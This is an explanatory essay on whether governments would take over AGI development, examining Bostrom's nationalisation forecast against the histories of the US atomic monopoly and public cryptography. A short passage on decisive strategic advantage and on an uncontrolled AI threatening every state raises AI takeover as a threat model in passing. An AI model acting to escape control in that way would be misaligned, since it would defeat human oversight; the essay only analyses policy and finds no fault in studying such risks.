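# Would governments take over the development of AGI if they saw it as a threat to their power?

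## Bostrom's argument that governments would take over AGI development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Private firms do most of the work towards it, especially frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Governments buy their products, fund some research and regulate parts of the market, but have largely let the companies decide what to build and when.

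Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that governments paid AI projects little attention because hardly anyone expected a breakthrough soon, and that governments would try to take over such projects once they believed a breakthrough was near. The argument is on pages 84 and 85, in a chapter on who would win a race to build superhuman AI, and it uses some of that chapter's vocabulary.

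### AGI, superintelligence and decisive strategic advantage

No agreed test for AGI exists. Bostrom (p. 3) describes machines with common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason and plan across a wide range of domains. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, adopt a more measurable standard, which requires a system to match or beat nine in ten skilled adults at many different kinds of mental work. The disagreement matters for officials who wait for proof that AGI has arrived, because nobody has the authority to declare that it has.

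Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) write that it could bring revolutionary technological and economic advances much faster than people are used to. A government might therefore treat it as more than another profitable industry.

The chapter's central term is decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom says a project has when its lead in technology and other assets is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). Whether any project gets one depends largely on the speed of the takeoff, his word for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably complete it before the next one begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects may go through it at the same time.

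Bostrom gives an example of how a modest lead can grow. One project is six months ahead of its nearest rival. Each takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover, after which the system makes most of the improvements to itself, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader finishes in month twelve, while the rival reaches the crossover only in month fifteen. A six-month lead is not unusual. Bostrom compared the dates at which the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategic technologies, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, and found gaps of between one month and five years. In this example, officials who noticed the leading project only at its crossover would have three months to respond before it reached strong superintelligence.

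Bostrom also distinguishes the people who build such a system from those who control whether, how and when it is built. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak. Its scientists and engineers answered to the military, the military to the government, and the government ultimately to the voters. By the same logic, a government that took over an AI project could keep the researchers in their jobs and change only whom they answered to.

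### What Bostrom expected states to do

On page 84, Bostrom forecasts that governments "would likely seek to nationalize" a project inside their borders once they believed it was nearing a takeoff. Nationalisation is the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. He cites the extreme security implications of superintelligence as the reason, but does not defend it at length.

Bostrom wrote in 2014 that intelligence agencies did not appear to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, though he conceded in a note that they might be looking without appearing to. He attributed this apparent inattention to a widely shared perception that superintelligence was nowhere near. If prestigious scientists came to believe there was a substantial chance that it was imminent, he argued, the major agencies would probably start to monitor the groups and individuals doing the relevant research.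 The state could then promptly nationalise any project that showed enough progress. If political elites took the risk seriously, they might also regulate civilian work in sensitive areas or outlaw it.

The verbs weaken through the list, from "would likely" and "would probably" to "could" and "might". Bostrom writes in his preface that he placed every such qualifier deliberately, so the differences deserve some weight. He is fairly confident that a state would want control of a project it believed to be near takeoff. He is much less confident that it would ban private work. A state monopoly requires such a ban, because it allows only the state, or bodies it authorises, to develop a technology.

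A powerful state might also try to acquire projects abroad through espionage, theft, kidnapping, bribery, threats or military conquest, and might destroy a project that it could not acquire, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent. Theft could be easier than it was with earlier strategic technologies because, as Bostrom points out in another note, an early AI system is software, which a thief could send over a network or carry out on a portable memory device. He allows that strong global institutions might instead place promising projects under international control, but he expects a country that thought it could succeed alone would be tempted to try.

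A state agency may need to watch only the few best-resourced AGI projects to keep track of the leader, but it would have to watch far more to prevent all work outside authorised institutions, because many small groups and individuals can make at least some progress. Bostrom thought AI research was harder to monitor than work that needs heavy equipment, since a researcher needed only a personal computer and, for some of the theory, pen and paper. Even so, capable people leave a trail of papers, conference talks, degrees, forum posts and correspondence with one another. A secret project disguised as an ordinary software firm would be harder to find, because only skilled readers of its code could tell what it was for.

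The remark about the personal computer is now out of date, which strengthens the rest of the argument. Bullock and colleagues write that much of the recent progress in AI has come from larger models, more data and more computing power. They cite an analysis in which Epoch, a research group, identified power supply and chip manufacturing as the most immediate constraints on even larger training runs. A company that needs that much electricity and that many scarce chips cannot easily hide. Frontier AI development now resembles the capital-intensive work that Bostrom considered easier to monitor, though small projects remain about as hard to police as he said.

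States might still fail to recognize an AGI breakthrough in time. Some breakthroughs give little warning. Bureaucracies can be too rigid to grasp a development that outsiders see clearly, and the subject could become taboo through religious or political controversy, or through association with hype. Bostrom also expects resistance from interested parties. Industry groups might lobby to protect a profitable business, and academics might unite against colleagues who voice concern. He concludes that a total intelligence failure is possible, especially if the breakthrough comes before the issue is prominent. Leaders may also ignore good intelligence. He notes that it took a handful of physicists great effort to get the Manhattan Project started.

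The sociologist Mark Carrigan, in *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, quotes the passage and finds it politically naive, partly because Bostrom writes as though technology firms were outside the national security system. Carrigan makes this objection in one sentence and offers no evidence, but it has merit. Agencies do not need to search for a firm that already works for them, so the monitoring Bostrom describes would be easier. They may also be able to get what they want from the firm by contract, which would make nationalisation less necessary.

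### Belief, motive and capacity

Bostrom does not set his argument out in steps. It comes down to three premises:

1. **Belief.** Officials with the power to act come to think that there is a substantial chance that a project is close to superintelligence.
2. **Motive.** They judge that leaving the project in private hands would endanger the state's security or position by more than a takeover would cost.
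3. **Capacity.** The state can find the relevant projects, and it has the legal, technical and coercive means to take them over or stop them.

The argument's possible conclusions depend on these premises to different degrees. Belief is nearly enough for agencies to start watching AI companies, since watching takes few resources. To try to take over the leading project, a government also needs a motive and enough capacity to know which project leads. To succeed, it must get hold of the computers and the software, keep the staff and carry on with the work. A state monopoly requires the most, because the government has to want control over everybody's research, including projects too far behind to threaten anyone yet, and has to run the surveillance to enforce the ban. A worldwide monopoly would need the same reach inside other countries, some of them with nuclear weapons. If a government seized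 a single company, that would support Bostrom's forecast that governments would attempt a takeover, but it would be little evidence about whether a monopoly would follow.

In Bostrom's account, belief also has to spread from prestigious scientists to the intelligence agencies and then to political leaders, and it can fail to spread at either step.

Bostrom takes the lack of visible government effort to monitor, control or build AGI as a sign that governments don't believe it is near. But a government might believe that AGI is near and see no threat in it, or see a threat and lack the means to act. These explanations look the same from the outside. A change in the scientists' views should end the inaction only if disbelief is the cause.

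Bostrom returned to nationalisation in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), which argues that the effect of AI developers sharing more of what they know depends on what they share. Openness about what their systems can do and how fast they are likely to improve might make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see exactly when and where it had to intervene. Openness about science and source code may make it less likely, because the work would spread over many groups in many countries and be harder for any one government to take over, and because researchers used to sharing may grow more hostile to government control.

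Publishing capabilities strengthens the premise about governments' belief, while publishing code weakens the premise about their capacity. The developer most exposed to a takeover is therefore one that advertises what its models can do but doesn't release them, which is roughly what the leading American companies do. But when everyone has the same algorithms, whoever has the most computing power has the advantage, and Bostrom thinks governments could control computing power to some extent. Open code would therefore make it harder for governments to control the algorithms but still leave them a way to control development. This argument is reasoned from first principles and isn't supported by historical cases. In 2017, Bostrom also didn't decide whether government control would be good, since that might depend on who would otherwise hold the technology. His 2025 proposal would keep AGI in investor-owned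 companies.

### Three threats to a state's position

Bostrom spends the fewest words on the premise about governments' motive. "Security implications" can cover at least three different fears, which would lead a government to respond in different ways.

One reason a government might take over AGI development is fear of a rival state. A foreign power with a decisive strategic advantage could dictate terms to everyone else. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) calls for a state-led American effort on these grounds. It argues that superintelligence could give an unmatched advantage to whoever builds and controls it, and that espionage and sabotage, above all by China, threaten American laboratories. This fear also has the best historical record of moving governments to large efforts. Bostrom notes that many Manhattan Project scientists said they worked mainly out of fear that Nazi Germany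 would get the bomb before the Allies, and that the Cold War provided much of the impetus for the Apollo programme. He suspects that many governments would find it difficult to mount such an intensive and secretive effort in peacetime.

Yet a government that fears a rival wants speed and secrecy, and it may not need ownership to get either. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an online essay, argues this by supposing that AGI becomes a general supply of intelligence for thousands of production processes, each with its own tools and infrastructure. A government could then keep its military secrets without controlling the whole industry that produces the intelligence, much as it does with most military technologies. This is a strong answer to the fear of a rival, but it doesn't apply to a government that fears the company itself, or the AI.

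A domestic company with AGI could become more powerful than the state. Bullock and colleagues give the fullest account of this threat. They borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor" in which state and society balance each other and people stay free. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction, towards what they call a despotic Leviathan, a state whose powers of surveillance and control have outgrown every check, or an absent Leviathan, a state that has lost legitimacy relative to private actors with their own AGI. They argue that if AGI capabilities spread quickly to such actors, the country could become hard to govern at all. This could happen without any company rebelling. Their paper is a conceptual analysis, not a forecast that states will seize companies, but it shows the loss of authority a government would be trying to avoid by taking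 AGI out of private hands. It also shows that doing so would move the state towards despotism.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought an economically dominant company was much more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start stealing the world's resources unpunished. He was commenting on *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group that Katja Grace ran on Bostrom's book. The discussion concerned a team with a budget of a billion dollars, and Christiano reckoned that even a thousandfold rise in productivity would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Bostrom writes on page 79 of the book that a frontrunner might be especially vulnerable to taxation, to a break-up under anti-monopoly rules or to expropriation, which is the taking of property by a state, with or without full compensation.

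Christiano made an exception for a rapid and unexpected jump in capabilities, and this exception reveals a problem with the argument that governments would take over in time. If takeoff is slow, officials have years to watch the company grow, and for most of that time it remains weak enough to seize. If takeoff is fast, the company becomes a real danger to the state, but it may do so before any ministry has drafted an order to seize it. A takeover is therefore most plausible at intermediate speeds, when the company alarms officials while they can still seize it.

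The remaining fear is of an AI that nobody controls. Such a system would threaten every state at once, including its host, and changing its owner would not make it safer. A government with this fear has reason to slow or stop the work, and to worry about every project that might cause the accident, however far behind. Bostrom and colleagues provide a justification such a government could use. If the world would otherwise suffer a catastrophic failure of coordination, they consider it desirable that somebody be able to stabilise it in time, whether through intensive global surveillance, strict suppression of dangerous technology or a single highest authority for the whole world. They add in a note that stabilisation may involve centralising control of the technology. They do not say that a government must do the stabilising, and they are describing what good policy would require rather than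 predicting what governments will do.

The same paper also describes a more self-interested motive. Superintelligence could redistribute wealth and power so drastically that even the best-placed actors might lose their position to an upstart, and it might offer special opportunities to usurp existing power structures. Anyone who expects to lose out has a reason to want continuity, and sitting governments have more to lose than most. They might also gain. The paper suggests that automated security and surveillance could let a regime stay in power without the support of wider elites or the public.

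These fears can conflict within one government. It may want to speed up AGI development because it fears a rival, but slow it down because it fears an uncontrolled AI. A company that seems too powerful at home may also be the government's best hope against a foreign competitor. Predicting what a threatened state will do therefore requires knowing what it feels threatened by.

### From regulation to state monopoly

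"Taking over" can mean several things, and they differ in who owns the company and who makes its decisions.

| Degree of control | What the state does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Sets rules, while the owners keep the company and run it | The US requirement that a new type of airliner have a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration |
| Soft nationalisation | Controls a company's main decisions without owning it | The US government's operation of the railways from December 1917 to March 1920, during which the shareholders kept ownership |
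| Nationalisation | Takes over ownership of the company or its assets | Britain's coal mines, which became public property in 1947 |
| State monopoly | Reserves a technology for itself and the bodies it authorises | Atomic energy in the United States under a law of 1946 |

A state need not take these steps in order. It can create a monopoly without nationalising any company, by banning private work and opening its own laboratory. It can also nationalise one company and leave its competitors alone, which is all that Bostrom's main forecast requires. Soft nationalisation can give a government most of what it wants while the company keeps its shareholders, staff and name.

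American law gives the government some ways to strongly influence a company's decisions without taking ownership of it. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritise government orders. The government can also designate a supplier a supply-chain risk if it finds that the supplier endangers national security, which restricts the use of that supplier's products in government work. Under the deemed-export rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country counts as exporting it, so export controls can limit what a company shares with some of its own employees.

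Monopolies also end. Bostrom's longest-lived example is China's monopoly on silk production, which lasted over two thousand years (p. 80). China executed anyone who revealed the technique or took silkworms out of the country. Around AD 300, according to a story that Bostrom suspects is too good to be true, a Japanese expedition obtained some silkworm eggs and seized four young women, whom it forced to explain the craft. Whether or not this happened, any monopoly over knowledge is vulnerable because people can carry the knowledge across a border.

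Four questions help assess how far a historical or political case supports the argument. The first is when the state came to see a threat, which is evidence about what it believed and whether scientists or events led it to that belief. The second is whether it feared a rival state, a company at home or a technology out of control, which is evidence about its motive. The third is whether it took control of the companies, the materials, the people, the publications or only the sale of the product, which shows how far it went from regulation towards monopoly. The fourth is what limited or ended that control, because those limits are the best available measure of the state's capacity.

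## Atomic energy, 1939 to 1964: from indifference to a legal monopoly

The history of atomic energy in the United States is the closest precedent for what Bostrom predicted. In early 1939 the federal government took almost no interest in nuclear fission. By the end of 1942 it had committed half a billion dollars to building atomic bombs, and from 1946 it was a crime to produce bomb material without the government's permission. The government then gradually gave up parts of this monopoly, and from 1964 private companies could own nuclear fuel.

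### From the first warning to full commitment

Two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, discovered fission just before Christmas 1938. A uranium nucleus could split in two when a neutron hit it. Physicists soon realised that the split also released more neutrons, which might split further nuclei. Such a chain reaction could generate power if controlled, or cause an enormous explosion if not. Niels Bohr brought news of the discovery to American physicists in January 1939.

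Few experts expected a weapon soon. Ernest Rutherford dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933, as Gosling (2010) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy. Enrico Fermi, who was trying to produce a chain reaction, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb" in 1939. The warning to the US government came from a few refugee scientists, including the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that the German government was probably supporting the research. He also noted, according to the Department of Energy's online history, that Germany had stopped selling uranium.

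Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt informally, briefed him on the letter on 11 October. Roosevelt was noncommittal and worried about finding the money, but at breakfast the next morning he agreed that atomic energy was worth exploring. Szilard and his colleagues had misread the two-month wait as a sign that the president did not take the danger seriously. Gosling attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe.

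Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee, which met on 21 October. The government first spent money in February 1940, when it provided just $6,000 for materials for Fermi and Szilard's experiments at Columbia University. University laboratories did most of the work in 1939 and 1940, mainly with money from private foundations.

In June 1940, just before France fell, Roosevelt put uranium research under a new National Defense Research Committee led by Vannevar Bush, a science administrator. Bush barred foreign-born scientists from the committee and blocked the publication of further articles on uranium. Censorship required few resources, so the government could impose it more than a year before it had good evidence that a bomb was feasible.

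Evidence that a bomb was feasible arrived in July 1941. Until then, American reviewers had been discouraging. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences reported in May that a bomb was not possible before 1945, and a second panel promised no immediate applications. The first panel had considered only bombs that used slow neutrons. Slow neutrons could split uranium-235, an isotope that makes up 0.7 per cent of natural uranium, but the metal might blow itself apart before much of it had reacted. The MAUD Committee, a British group studying nuclear weapons, concluded in July that fast neutrons would also work if the uranium-235 was pure enough. It estimated that ten kilograms would produce an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb and that it could be ready in about two years.

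Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. The president told him to find out as quickly as possible whether a bomb could be built and what it would cost, but not to start production without further approval. An American panel broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November, a month before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor brought the United States into the war. Roosevelt approved the next steps in January 1942, and the Army took over construction that summer. On 28 December 1942 he authorised full-scale plants, with a budget of $500 million.

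Roosevelt took three years and two and a half months to go from the first warning to full commitment. He ordered a serious study almost two years after that warning, but less than three months after the MAUD report reached Washington. At that pace, the three months that officials might have in Bostrom's example of a leading AI project would be enough time to order a study but not to act on the result.

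Officials changed their minds because they saw evidence that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt had a motive from the start, since he already believed in October 1939 that the United States could not let Hitler be the only one with such a bomb. But he had no reason to think that anyone could build it in time to affect the war until the MAUD Committee, whose members were scientists he and Bush trusted, gave him one. This supports Bostrom's view that governments act when eminent scientists tell them a breakthrough is near. The war was also a major reason for the change. By the spring of 1942, Gosling writes, the project had plenty of money and too little time.

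The Americans feared a rival state, Germany, and overestimated the threat. The German programme never got beyond the laboratory and had stalled by mid-1942, months before Roosevelt approved the plants. The Allies learned this only from an intelligence mission late in the war. A government that mistakenly believed a rival was close to AGI could respond just as strongly as if the belief were correct.

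The Manhattan Project had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war. That is roughly $30–50 billion in today's money, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's history *The Manhattan Project*, which adds that the B-29 bomber cost even more. Many of the project's workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling argues that the secrecy freed the project's leaders from peacetime politics, because General Leslie Groves, who ran it, could count on funding as long as the White House backed him.

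Groves contracted with companies instead of seizing them. He asked the chemical firm DuPont to build and run a plutonium plant, appealing to its managers' patriotism, and they resisted before agreeing. The government paid for the plants, and industry supplied the engineering. This fits Carrigan's objection that a state may not need to nationalise firms that already work for it.

### How the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 worked

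After the war, officials wanted to keep atomic energy under government control. Groves and Bush told the House of Representatives that nothing else could prevent its misuse. Much of the argument that followed was about which part of the government should be in charge. Many of the project's scientists opposed the first bill because it would have kept research under military control and exposed people who broke its security rules to ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine. President Harry Truman withdrew his support for that bill, and on 1 August 1946 he signed another that created a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission.

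The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made the Commission the sole owner of all plants that could make fissionable material, mainly plutonium and enriched uranium. The only exceptions were research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could operate the Commission's plants, but only under contract and with frequent inspections.

The Commission also became the owner of all fissionable material in the country, including any that private researchers might make later. It could supply researchers and doctors with amounts too small for a weapon, but it kept ownership of the material. Uranium ore could remain privately owned, but nobody could sell or export a significant quantity of mined ore without a licence.

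The rules on information went further than ordinary secrecy, under which an official has to decide to classify a document. The Act restricted "all data" about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power, until the Commission decided that publication would do no harm. This applied to everyone's work. If a university physicist with no government contract had worked out a better way to make plutonium, her notes would have been restricted as soon as she wrote them. Such information is usually called "born secret", although the phrase does not appear in the Act. Disclosing it with intent to harm the United States could be punished by death. It was also a crime to disclose it with intent to help a foreign country, or with reason to believe that disclosure would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

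Congress treated inventions similarly. It revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons, banned new patents on them, and required inventors to report their discoveries to the Commission. People who lost patents or material had a right to just compensation. Anyone who thought the Commission's offer was too low could take half of it and sue for more.

Private research remained legal, and Congress directed the Commission to support it. The Commission could also license a commercial use, but only after it had reported on the likely effects and Congress had had ninety days to consider the report. The result in practice was what *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the official history of American nuclear regulation, calls a "virtual Government monopoly".

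Revoking the patents was a form of expropriation, but the Act otherwise took little from anybody because the government had already paid for the industry. Congress was keeping competitors out of a field that the state occupied. The Act is therefore strong evidence that a democracy will create a state monopoly in peacetime, but weak evidence for Bostrom's forecast that it would nationalise somebody else's successful project.

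### The monopoly among states and the Baruch Plan

An American law could stop private work in the United States but not work by other governments. In September 1944, Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard and another leader of the project, warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after Hiroshima, while the American government still held its monopoly at home.

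Bush and Conant thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attacks could give the United States security. Their approach became the basis of an American government report in March 1946, and then of the Baruch Plan. Bernard Baruch, a veteran adviser to American presidents, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would control all atomic activities that endangered world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Once the system was working, countries would stop making bombs and destroy those they had. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties and could not use a United Nations veto to escape them.

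The two sides disagreed about the veto and about whether international controls or a ban on the bomb should come first. Under the plan, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching controls were in place. The Soviet Union would therefore have to accept inspections and forgo a bomb while the United States still had some. It wanted the bomb banned before an authority existed, and argued that it could not negotiate fairly while the Americans could use their monopoly to coerce others. But an immediate ban would have deprived the United States of its deterrent while its army was demobilising and, in its view, Soviet troops threatened eastern Europe. Neither side changed its position in six months of talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the plan came to a vote at the end of December, and by early 1947 it had failed.

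Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude from this period that radical schemes for international control can win broad support when a technology threatens human survival, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". The problem may extend beyond the early Cold War, since *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* reports no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. The United States could not secure a worldwide monopoly even when it alone had the bomb and was offering to hand control to an international body. A country that merely led in AGI would find it even harder to persuade its rivals to stop.

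### How Congress loosened the monopoly at home

Congress opened atomic energy to private companies in two stages, though it never gave up control of weapons.

| What the state controlled | 1946 | 1954 | 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants that make fissionable material | State ownership, except for small research facilities | Private ownership with a licence | No change |
| Nuclear fuel | State ownership | State ownership, with private use under licence | Private ownership with a licence |
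| Technical data | Restricted until the Commission released them | Easier access for companies | No change |
| Atomic weapons | State only | State only | State only |

Fear of rivals, which had helped create the monopoly, also helped loosen it. Walker and Wellock find that projected energy demand gave officials no urgent reason to build reactors in the early 1950s. But officials worried that Britain and, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian nuclear power. Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race" and warned that countries short of energy might gravitate towards the Soviet Union if it won. Officials also wanted to show that a technology that had just produced the hydrogen bomb could do some good. Companies told Congress that they could make no progress without access to technical information.

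The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* allowed private companies to own plants under licence, but the state still owned the fuel. In his *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, Eisenhower (1954) welcomed the initiative and resources that industry would bring, and stressed that the government could now give its allies some information about atomic weapons that they needed for their defence. By then the Soviet Union had its own bombs, so there was less to gain from withholding information from American companies and allies.

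In 1946, competition with the Soviet Union seemed to require secrecy and state ownership, but by 1954 it seemed to require speed, which many officials thought private companies would provide. A government's fear of a rival is therefore not enough to predict that it will take over an industry. The government must also believe that it can move faster, or keep secrets better, than companies can.

The companies were in no hurry, because nuclear power was certain to cost much more than power from coal or oil and an accident was possible. Still, by August 1955 five power companies or groups of companies had announced plans for nuclear plants, which was more than the Commission had expected. The government had previously kept companies out, but to encourage them the Commission now offered to subsidise research and to waive its charges for fuel use for seven years. Some members of Congress thought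 this was too slow. In 1956 Albert Gore and Chet Holifield proposed that the Commission build six pilot plants itself, and Congress narrowly rejected the idea.

State ownership of the fuel ended after eighteen years on 26 August 1964, when Congress (1964) abolished the state's legal title but kept the requirement for a licence. The Commission could keep leasing fuel to the operators of power reactors until the end of 1970, and the last of those leases had to end by mid-1973. Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called state ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". The government could give up ownership because licences and inspections protected the same interests at less cost to the industry.

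### How well the analogy fits AGI

People who call for a Manhattan Project for AI assume that a government could repeat what Roosevelt's did, and there is a good case that it could. Scientists warned about the bomb while most of their colleagues were sceptical. Officials did little for two years, then changed their minds within months of receiving a credible technical estimate. Officials today could react to AGI in the same way, so their inaction before such an estimate would be weak evidence of what they would do after it.

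A government could also control AI the way Congress controlled atomic energy. Congress took the plants and the material instead of trying to license every physicist, and it exempted research facilities too small to make a bomb. A government could set a similar threshold for the computing power used to train AI models and leave smaller projects alone. It could also keep the existing companies as contractors, as Groves did with DuPont. Congress has shown that it will restrict ideas that private citizens develop with their own money, and a government would need that power to stop AI researchers from publishing.

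The analogy is weaker here because an AI model would be harder to guard than nuclear material. In 1942 the Manhattan Project could list its sources of uranium ore: 1,200 tons in storage on Staten Island, supplies from Canada, and the Colorado Plateau, the only source in the United States. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original intact. Controlling chips would limit who could train a new model, but would do much less to contain one that had already leaked. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* also warns that controls on proliferation may work less well for AI than they have for nuclear weapons.

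Atomic energy also had no customers in 1946, so a ban on commercial use deprived people only of something they might have had later. AI companies, by contrast, already sell to businesses, the public and the government. A government that shut down private development would have to interrupt these services or provide them itself.

The most important difference from AGI is that the government had no private atomic industry to displace. The laboratories that worked on fission before the war belonged mostly to universities, which were short of money and welcomed government support. By 1946 the government had paid for the large plants, and it had no shareholders to buy out or chief executives to overrule. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, own or rent their computers, employ the leading researchers and can pay for lawyers and lobbyists. Once companies began to enter atomic energy, Congress loosened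 the government's monopoly, first in 1954 and again in 1964. A government that wanted a monopoly over AGI would instead have to take control from an industry that already exists.

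## Public cryptography, 1970 to 2000: a monopoly the state could not keep

Congress could keep private companies out of atomic energy because bomb material came from large plants that the government already owned. Cryptography, the science of secret codes, needed no such plants. In the mid-twentieth century the US government had a near monopoly on advanced cryptographic work, most of it done at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. When university researchers began to publish comparable work in the 1970s, the agency saw a threat almost at once and spent two decades trying to contain it. It failed to keep strong encryption from the public, though it got some of what it wanted by other means.

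### How public-key cryptography threatened the NSA

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In older systems the sender and receiver needed the same secret key, which somebody had to deliver in advance. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid this. In public-key cryptography, each user publishes one key of a pair and keeps the other private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the private key will decrypt it. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical version, called RSA. It works because multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. Even with small primes, finding that 3,233 is the product of 53 and 61 takes longer than multiplying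 them. Nobody at the time could recover two hundred-digit primes from their product.

The NSA mainly feared what foreign states would do with published cryptographic methods. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) lists the government's reasons for opposing open publication. Other governments might adopt ciphers that the NSA could not break, notice weaknesses in the ciphers they already used, or learn something that helped them break American ones. The last worry was serious because codes and machines stayed in use for decades. Some American equipment in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the NSA was working on replacements meant to last until 2030.

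### The secret discovery at GCHQ

James Ellis, who worked for GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had the idea of public-key cryptography before Diffie and Hellman. He called it "non-secret encryption" in two 1970 papers, which GCHQ later released, according to The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography*. His colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson worked out practical methods over the next few years, including the one now known as RSA.

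GCHQ disclosed none of this until December 1997, weeks after Ellis died. It had kept the discovery secret for national security reasons, according to The New York Times' *NY Times on history of public key crypto* (1997), and a spokesman attributed the release to the new Labour government's drive for openness. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to a parallel invention.

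At least one government already cared about public-key cryptography in 1975, but an outsider would have seen no sign of it. The NSA also treated the method as classified before it appeared in print, according to an internal history quoted in Corrigan-Gibbs (2014). This gives some weight to Bostrom's caveat that intelligence agencies might be watching AI projects without showing it. But secrecy gave GCHQ a lead of only about six years, because it could not stop other people from having the same idea.

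### Warnings, secrecy orders and voluntary review

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, giving only his home address. The institute had published Hellman's work and was about to hold a symposium at Cornell University with more papers on cryptography. Meyer warned that American arms-export rules covered cryptography, that many of the papers needed government approval, and that the institute and the authors might be prosecuted.

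A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own initiative. However, *Cold War III*, a volume of the NSA's declassified history, says that the agency "hunted diligently for a way to stop cryptography from going public" and was already considering the export rules as one way to do so.

Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, advised Hellman that publication was legal. The laws on classified information, including the Atomic Energy Act, did not seem to cover unclassified work on codes, and a prosecution under the arms-export law might not survive a First Amendment challenge. Schwartz recommended that Hellman present his students' papers for them, since a long court case would be harder on a doctoral student than on a tenured professor. Hellman did so on 10 October 1977, with the two students standing on the stage, and the government took no action. The warning had also come too late.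 *Scientific American* had described RSA in August, and its inventors had offered a technical report to anyone who sent MIT a stamped envelope, which drew 7,000 requests.

The NSA had stronger legal authority when an inventor applied for a patent. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 let the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In April 1978 the office imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device, and on three Seattle engineers with an inexpensive voice scrambler. Davida faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he told anyone but federal agents how his device worked. The Patent Office did not say why the invention was dangerous or how long the order would last.

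NSA officials disagreed about the secrecy order on the scrambler. According to a declassified article that readers quote in the comments on Bruce Schneier's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021), the agency's research and communications-security directorates both thought the order pointless because the technique was already public. The directorate that intercepted foreign messages wanted it anyway. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director since July 1977, chose to "err on the side of national security". The inventors protested, newspapers took up their cause, and the government lifted both orders before the end of 1978. The law remained in force, but the NSA could not use it against researchers who published a method without trying to patent it.

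Inman then tried to get a law like the one that had created the atomic monopoly. His lawyers drafted a bill for a US Cryptologic Board that could have restricted sensitive work for up to five years, with prison terms of up to five years for offenders. *Cold War III* describes the draft as "basically dead on arrival". Many in Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade, and President Jimmy Carter's staff wanted to protect academic freedom. Carter had also just given the Commerce Department responsibility for cryptography that protected private and commercial information. In 1946 officials had argued about which part of the government should control atomic energy, but thirty years later much of the government did not want anyone to have that kind of control over cryptography.

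Inman could only try persuasion. In January 1979 he gave the first public speech by an NSA director and proposed a dialogue with researchers. The American Council on Education set up a study group, which recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. Only Davida dissented, partly because he feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

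Researchers cooperated, and by 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, which it resolved with the authors. Its officials still worried that a "blockbuster" paper might get through. Voluntary review was feasible only because the field was tiny. Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers and fewer than a hundred papers a year. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that the system lasted about a decade and broke down as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

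### Export controls and the Clipper chip

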